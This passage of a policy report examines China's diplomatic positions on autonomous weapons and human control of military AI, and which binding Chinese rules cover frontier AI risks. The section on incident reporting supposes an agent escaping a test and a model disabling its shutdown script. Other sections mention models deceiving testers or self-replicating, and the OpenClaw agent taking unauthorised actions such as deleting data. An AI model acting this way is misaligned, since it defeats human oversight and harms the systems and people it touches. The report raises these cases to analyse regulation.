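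A second argument is that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. China wanted the talks to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people. The argument is strongest for guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, because they have to fire within seconds, when a human decision might come too late, and they mostly shoot at objects. However, countries could exempt such guns by name and still ban autonomous weapons that target people.

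China also argued that because much of the technology has civilian uses, a broad discussion would raise more disagreements and make any outcome less likely. A narrow ban that governments accept may be worth more than a broad one they reject, especially under the consensus rule. But a narrow ban is useful only if it covers a weapon that some government might otherwise use.

China was more open about its interest in the technology in its 2018 paper, which said that no "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" should impede the development of AI. Kania suggests that China also wanted to keep its options open and to put pressure on the United States, whose public is more sensitive to the subject. Kania connects this with "legal warfare", the Chinese military's idea of using law to gain an advantage over an adversary. Both motives are plausible, but the diplomatic papers cannot confirm them, because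 a government that sincerely wanted a limited ban could have written the same texts.

### Human control in the general papers on military AI

Alongside the weapons talks, China has published broader papers on military AI. It submitted the first on 13 December 2021. According to Xinhua (2021), Ambassador Li Song called it China's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, and the first of its kind under the CCW.

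The paper, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers far more than autonomous weapons. The ministry asks countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, because this could cause miscalculation and upset the strategic balance. It also asks them never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and to restrict the military use of AI data. It opposes "man-made barriers" in science and technology, which would include many export controls. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, the ministry repeated the paper's request for a "prudent and responsible" attitude.

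The ministry wrote that weapons "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The second requirement is weaker, since a country can make an effort and fail, but it addresses the right problem. Less than three months earlier, China's Ethical Norms had given people the right to halt a civilian AI system, and this paper applied much the same idea to weapons.

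The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish", arguing that readers of such a document first want to know whether the country intends to develop autonomous weapons. This is too harsh on the passages about control, which would rule out some designs if China enforced them. But the paper doesn't name any weapon that China would give up.

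The later papers keep the phrase about human control and drop the part about suspension.

| Chinese text | Legal ban or protocol | Human control of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, December 2016 | A binding protocol on use | Needs a strict definition |
| Position paper, April 2018 | None, but the delegation proposed a ban on use days later | Interaction between humans and machines helps prevent indiscriminate killing |
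| Military AI paper, December 2021 | None | Required, with efforts to let people suspend a weapon at any time |
| Working paper, August 2022 | A ban on weapons with all five traits | Required for acceptable weapons, which people can suspend at any time |
| Submission to the UN, April 2025 | None | Required, with humans finally responsible |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | None | Required, to prevent "unauthorized actions" |

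China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) in response to a UN General Assembly request for views on military AI. The ministry proposed testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels", applying the 2023 Initiative's wording to military systems. Such testing could reveal that a targeting system confuses ambulances with troop carriers before an army uses it. However, the ministry did not set the risk levels and left each country to make its own rules.

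In the white paper, as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government adds that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. It says the use of drone swarms, intelligent weapons and AI-assisted systems in recent conflicts has caused international concern. It promises that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and says in the same sentence that China is bringing AI into its armed forces in line with global military trends and its own defence needs. These statements are compatible only if countries adopting the same technology because others are doing so does not by itself count as an arms race.

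The missing reference to suspension may not reflect a change of policy. The later texts contain little technical detail throughout, and the white paper covers topics from landmines to outer space. But the ability to stop a weapon is the most testable part of human control, because an inspector can check whether a recall command works more easily than whether a human is "finally responsible".

### The REAIM summits and votes at the UN

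China has been selective about initiatives outside the CCW. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. China endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more detailed "blueprint for action" from Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the summit in A Coruña, Spain.

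None of these texts is binding, so none would have given China new legal duties. China may object to the forum. In the white paper, the government rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by blocs of countries in emerging fields, and wants the UN to have the central role. But the forum cannot be the whole explanation, because the first summit was not a UN meeting either. The later texts were also more detailed, which may have mattered more.

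China abstained in December 2023 when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted for a CCW meeting that November, called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for the subject and supported further expert discussions there. The paper mentioned neither a ban nor the five traits.

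A good argument for negotiating within the CCW is that a treaty negotiated elsewhere might attract a hundred governments but none of the main military powers. The disadvantage became clear at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, where most countries wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the campaign for one.

Press reports did not blame China for the collapse of the Geneva talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites two EU diplomats who listed the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, but not China, as governments that resisted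 binding rules alongside Russia.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone, because Russia would not accept either. The countries agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus but did not decide whether it would be binding. The new deadline is 2028, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

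China's reported willingness fits its 2016 and 2022 proposals. It is weak evidence of which weapons China would agree to ban, since the conference never reached that question. If the talks do produce a draft, the five traits could matter again, because a protocol that adopted them would not cover the loitering munition. Because Russia was blocking negotiations in Geneva, neither China nor any other government had to show whether it would accept a treaty that restricted its own weapons.

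### Nuclear weapons and the leaders' statements

Chinese leaders have been most specific about human control when addressing nuclear weapons. When Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, the two affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verification, but unlike China's general papers on military AI, it specifies a particular decision that humans should control.

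A leader who orders a launch relies on other people and systems to report whether an attack is under way, where it came from and how much time remains. Requiring a human to make the decision would not prevent AI from doing all of this work. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack, the leader might have only minutes to question the warning. The final human authority in TC260's Framework 2.0 has the same weakness.

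China's nuclear policy bears on this problem indirectly. In the white paper, China calls on the five recognised nuclear powers to promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first, and notes that it proposed a treaty on this in 1994 and raised the idea again in July 2024. A country that kept such a promise would have less need of AI to speed up a first strike. It would still have to judge correctly whether it had been attacked, and it might want automated systems to make sure it could retaliate. The white paper's passage on military AI does not mention nuclear weapons or repeat the Lima statement, although the government published the paper only a year after that statement.

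Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, in the same week as the Geneva conference. Their governments' accounts differ in scope:

- Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).
- China's account, according to the same article, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
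- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found this in no written statement released after the talks.
- The United States said that the leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's summary.

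Bessent's version is the broadest military commitment and would cover nuclear weapons, loitering munitions and the choice of targets for an air strike. It is also the least certain, because only one side is reported to have described it and neither wrote it down. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

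The Chinese phrase was written down, but it is a standard formula that applies to all kinds of AI. The two governments had therefore discussed a wider range of military AI than in November 2024, but had published nothing as specific as that month's sentence on nuclear weapons. An unwritten understanding can still be useful if officials later turn it into rules, but until then each side can remember it differently.

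The Chinese government's public message on military AI had otherwise changed little. In September 2026 its deputy UN representative, Sun Lei, urged caution to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times. The foreign ministry had warned of both in 2021.

### Chinese military AI programmes

China has developed military AI throughout these talks. On 13 April 2018, the day its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. According to Kania, one aim of the contest was to explore new ideas for combat with intelligent swarms. Kania also lists Chinese military work on electronic warfare that adapts to an enemy's signals and on AI that helps commanders make decisions. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and other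 uncrewed vehicles.

These programmes don't contradict China's stated positions. The ban China proposed in 2018 covers only use, so it allows a contest to develop swarms. The five traits would exempt any swarm that an operator can recall or that attacks only certain targets. China's commitments are so narrow that it could keep them all and still build a large arsenal of autonomous weapons.

The evidence also does not establish that the PLA plans to let machines kill without supervision. Kania considers it unlikely that the PLA would send fully autonomous weapons into battle, partly because the technology was unreliable in 2018 and partly because the PLA's command culture is highly centralised and its leaders hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. The PLA is also the armed wing of the Communist Party, for which an unpredictable weapon could be a political danger as well as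 a military one. The concern about reliability has weakened as AI has improved. Kania expected controllability to remain a priority, but also found the PLA less troubled than others by the idea of a human supervising a weapon without directing it.

A parade or a contest shows that a military wants a type of machine, but not what the machine does when it loses its radio link, how many weapons one operator supervises, or whether a recall order takes priority over the mission. Those details would determine whether a weapon meets China's 2022 test of human control, but China has not proposed that countries disclose them to one another.

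## Which frontier-risk provisions are binding

China's main binding rules do not require developers to test models for loss of control, or to withhold a model that might escape human control. A company may have to report a loss of control, but only after the incident has harmed a computer network or its data.

The position on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is nearly the same. Developers are not required to test whether a model could help someone make such a weapon, or to withhold a model that could, and the Biosecurity Law does not change that. The 2023 rules on generative AI would probably require a company to report a user it caught trying to build such a weapon.

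Four instruments come closest to covering these risks.

| Instrument | Duty | Who has the duty | Penalty | Models not yet public | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Assess and file a service; act on illegal content and use | Providers of public services, with filing for those that could influence opinion | Orders to correct, suspension of the service | Outside the rules | Covered when a company runs one as a public service; unclear for posting the files |
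| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Protect networks; no new duty on AI | Network operators | Fines of up to RMB 10 million | Covers the security of the network, not the model's abilities | The same, for whoever runs the model |
| Cyber incident reporting measures, November 2025 | Report harm to networks and data | Network operators | Penalties under existing laws | Covered if a network or its data suffers harm | Covered for whoever runs the model |
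| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Monitor risks and respond | Party and government bodies | None for companies | No duty on developers | No duty on developers |

The proposed AI law could add duties, and the agent guidelines of May 2026 allow regulators to require filing and testing in sensitive sectors. The companies' safety pledges are voluntary.

### Registration and what its tests measure

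Registration is the main point at which Chinese regulators can stop an AI service before it launches. By the end of August 2025, companies had completed the filing process for 538 generative AI services and registered another 263 applications or functions, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues describe two requirements. A company first needs documents on its training data, annotation rules and plan for monitoring the service. Its model then has to pass tests for the 31 risks in the national standard on generative AI, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is formally voluntary, but its introduction states that it supports filing and registration. These requirements let regulators hold back a model for producing too much subversive or discriminatory content, but not for being able to deceive its developers or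 help with a pathogen.

A few of the standard's requirements could still reduce frontier risks:

- Developers should regularly inspect a model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. This might uncover sabotage, but a model can learn to deceive testers without anyone planting a trigger.
- They should keep the environment where they train a model separate from the one where it serves users. This makes leaks and improper access less likely.
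- Services used in critical infrastructure or automatic control need protection that matches the risk.
- Companies should repeat their safety assessment after an important update.

A company could do all of this without checking whether its model can copy itself. It is also unclear how strictly regulators will apply the standard. CSET, which translated it, questions whether regulators can enforce the more demanding measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

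The standard covers services offered to the public through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." Like the 2023 rules, it excludes models that a company uses only internally. It is less clear whether the standard covers posting a model's parameters for download, since the "etc." gives regulators some room to call that a service.

TC260's 2024 document partly covered open models by requiring companies that built a service on someone else's foundation model to use one that had been filed. This gave developers who wanted Chinese businesses to use their open models a reason to file them. The 2025 standard does not repeat this requirement, which in any case would not have stopped someone from downloading a model and running it privately.

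The lighter treatment of open models may be deliberate. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes open-source exemptions as an important part of China's regulatory framework.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

An October 2025 amendment added the first article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes this as bringing AI governance into a fundamental national security law. According to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), the new legal article provides for better ethical standards, stronger risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision.

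In the Chinese text quoted by the news site Huanqiu, the grammatical subject of the whole article is "the state" (国家). The state supports research, builds computing infrastructure and strengthens supervision, so the article places no duties on developers. It may still help regulators justify later rules on AI risk.

The amendment also raised the fines for failing to protect a network. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum for operators of critical infrastructure rose from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million (about $1.43 million). The new maximum applies to especially grave consequences, such as the loss of the infrastructure's main functions. For other operators, the maximum rose from RMB 100,000 to RMB 2 million (about $286,000), for grave consequences such as a large data leak.

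Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* notes that the amendment leaves network operators' obligations unchanged, so these fines enforce older duties. Regulators might therefore fine a company whose poor security let thieves copy a dangerous model, but the law gives them no similar basis for fining a company for training or releasing one. Even the higher maximum fine would be a minor expense for a large AI developer.

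Article 2 of the National People's Congress's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) covers the building, operation, maintenance and use of networks in mainland China. Unlike the generative AI rules, it isn't limited to services offered to the public, so it should cover the servers a company uses to train an unreleased model.

The law now also makes foreign organisations liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas before it covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. If the consequences are grave, the authorities can impose sanctions such as freezing assets. They might try to apply this provision to a foreign developer whose AI agent broke into Chinese systems, although it is unclear whether an attack that nobody ordered would count as the developer's activity.

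### When a company has to report an incident

The CAC's incident reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and set a four-hour deadline for reporting certain incidents. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the measures create no new substantive obligations, because the main reporting duties come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

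According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or their data and applications, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human action, a defect or an event beyond anyone's control. This breadth helps with loss of control because an operator can report the damage without first working out whether someone hijacked an AI agent or it went wrong by itself.

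But the definition depends on harm to a network or its contents, which leads to some odd results:

| Event | Would a company have to report it as a cyber incident? |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test and damages another company's systems | The damaged company probably would, if the effects were serious enough. The developer's duty is less clear, because the harm was on someone else's network. |
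| A model disables its shutdown script in a laboratory, and engineers cut the power | Probably not, because no network or data suffered harm |
| Thieves copy the parameters of an unreleased model | Probably, because data leaked from the developer's network |
| A chatbot explains how to make a pathogen | Probably not, because the network and its data are intact |

The failed shutdown might be the most useful of the four warnings, because other developers could check their own models before anyone was hurt. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that California requires large AI developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That rule could cover the pathogen case even though no computer was damaged.

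According to CBL Translations, the measures grade incidents using guidelines based on a national standard, GB/T 20986-2023. TC260 took the ten incident categories in its voluntary emergency guidelines for generative AI from the same standard. Companies can therefore use similar categories for both, but these are cybersecurity categories and suit a hacked model better than one that gives dangerous advice.

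### What the emergency plan adds

The National Emergency Response Plan (printed in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025) is meant for officials. It applies to how the Party leadership and the State Council respond to especially major emergencies, and it guides other emergency work across the country.

The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events. Cybersecurity and data security incidents come under accidents. None of the four classes includes AI among its examples, although AI is on the plan's separate list of risks to monitor. Officials would presumably classify an AI disaster by its effects, so a pathogen made with a chatbot's help could be a public health event, a terrorist attack or both. That should work reasonably well once the disaster has begun, and the plan recognises that emergencies often overlap, but it gives developers no instructions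 for preventing an AI disaster.

Zhang and colleagues read slightly too much into the mention of AI. They take it as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. But the same list includes financial anomalies, and the mention of AI does not indicate how large a disaster the drafters had in mind.

### The response to OpenClaw

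China responded quickly to the OpenClaw agent in early 2026, although it had no binding rule written for such systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, the open-source agent spread through technology companies and local governments before central regulators, citing data security, moved to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies.

In February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw could take unauthorised actions because it acts autonomously and has access to outside resources. This could happen through a misleading instruction, a faulty configuration or a malicious takeover. In March, CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. AIIA, the industry alliance, advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and to shut down, trace and correct abnormal behaviour.

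Zhang and colleagues regard the deletion risk as a limited but real case of an AI system departing from what its user wanted. They see similarities between the official response and the emergency measures they recommend. But the restrictions and warnings they describe were aimed at the agent's users, not its developers. The state can tell its own agencies and companies to stop using a product much more easily than it can recall open-source software from everyone else.

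### A proposal to add frontier tests to registration

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to approve a generative AI service only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities. Their proposal would build on the two existing requirements, company documents and model tests. The documents would include the policy, which should name several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities and the safeguards planned for each. The tests would cover catastrophic risks, perhaps using the Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations. Regulators could let developers choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds themselves and require particular safeguards at each.

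The proposal fits the company's policy into the four phases of China's emergency system: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Writing the policy would belong to prevention, and repeated testing to monitoring. If a model crossed a threshold, the company would already know what to do. The last two phases would need other measures, such as cutting off a runaway system's computing power and investigating what went wrong.

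The argument for making safety policies compulsory is persuasive. By December 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had still not published one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. A binding rule would at least prevent companies from abandoning their promises under competitive pressure.

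The case for using registration is less convincing. It would be quick, because the CAC already has the process and the staff, but it would leave out models that companies use only internally. Developers would also have little reason to test a model before training was complete, unless regulators required evidence of earlier tests. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a future law could impose a duty on frontier developers, which could cover models from the start.

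Test quality is another problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may underreport risks when they audit themselves, and that government requirements can become rigid. They cite a Concordia AI survey that found only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results, so public records may understate how much testing takes place.

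### How China appears in an international assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well 24 countries, including China, are prepared for frontier AI risks. The assessment does not represent any country's position. The conference's AI committee published it in November 2026. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project, as they did the conference's 2025 report. The writing group came from Renmin University, Zeng's institute, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself. Contributors included people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

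The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators. A country's tier depends on which conditions it meets, not on a points total.

The study deliberately gives no country, including China, an overall score or rank. Its discussion mostly compares groups of countries. China is one of eight upper-middle-income countries, a group that has made progress on institutions and risk monitoring but is weaker on accountability and international coordination.

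Only five of the 24 countries have "relatively stable arrangements" for reducing risks and controlling deployment, and only six have them for reporting incidents and near misses. China is therefore probably not unusual in lacking a duty to report near misses.

However, a high tier would not necessarily mean that a country tests for catastrophic risks. Two of the criteria are whether AI systems need approval, a licence or a filing before deployment, and whether the law requires an assessment beforehand. China's registration system seems to meet both, even though its tests do not cover weapons or self-replication. The researchers are stricter about incident reporting, where general cybersecurity rules do not count unless they mention AI.

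Their own recommendations go further than China's rules. They call for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

### Does enforcement follow political content?

A common criticism of Chinese AI regulation is that the state enforces what protects its control over information and leaves the rest to voluntary texts. Sheehan and Singer see controlling political content as the main purpose of the binding rules, and privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary. Zhang and colleagues cite two other studies that reach similar conclusions. One found that content safety was the common theme of China's AI rules, and the other, from the Asia Society, found that the government implicitly put control of information first when ranking risks.

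The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard supports the criticism. It recommends at least 200 forbidden keywords for each risk in the group headed by "socialist core values" and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for the other groups. The bank of questions that a model should refuse to answer also needs to cover only those two groups.

China's binding rules mostly cover harms that officials can already see, with political content the top priority but not the only one. The labelling rules also help people recognise deepfake fraud, and in April 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. When Huanqiu reported on the amended Cybersecurity Law, its example of a violation was an app that collected information in the background about users' other apps.

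Sheehan and Singer also see reason for optimism in China's tendency to turn voluntary guidance into binding standards quickly. The labelling duty's origins predate Framework 1.0, but it still shows that regulators can move fast, and they could probably do so for a frontier risk they considered urgent.

More than two years after Framework 1.0, no binding rule yet requires developers to test for loss of control. TC260 dropped its warning about long-term risks from the filing standard in the same period that labelling became mandatory.

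This does not prove that officials are indifferent, because deciding which test result makes a model too dangerous to release is much harder than checking whether a video has a label. Economic priorities probably matter too, since Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks. Even without a national AI law or a perfect test, regulators could begin by requiring companies to run existing tests and submit the results when they register a service.
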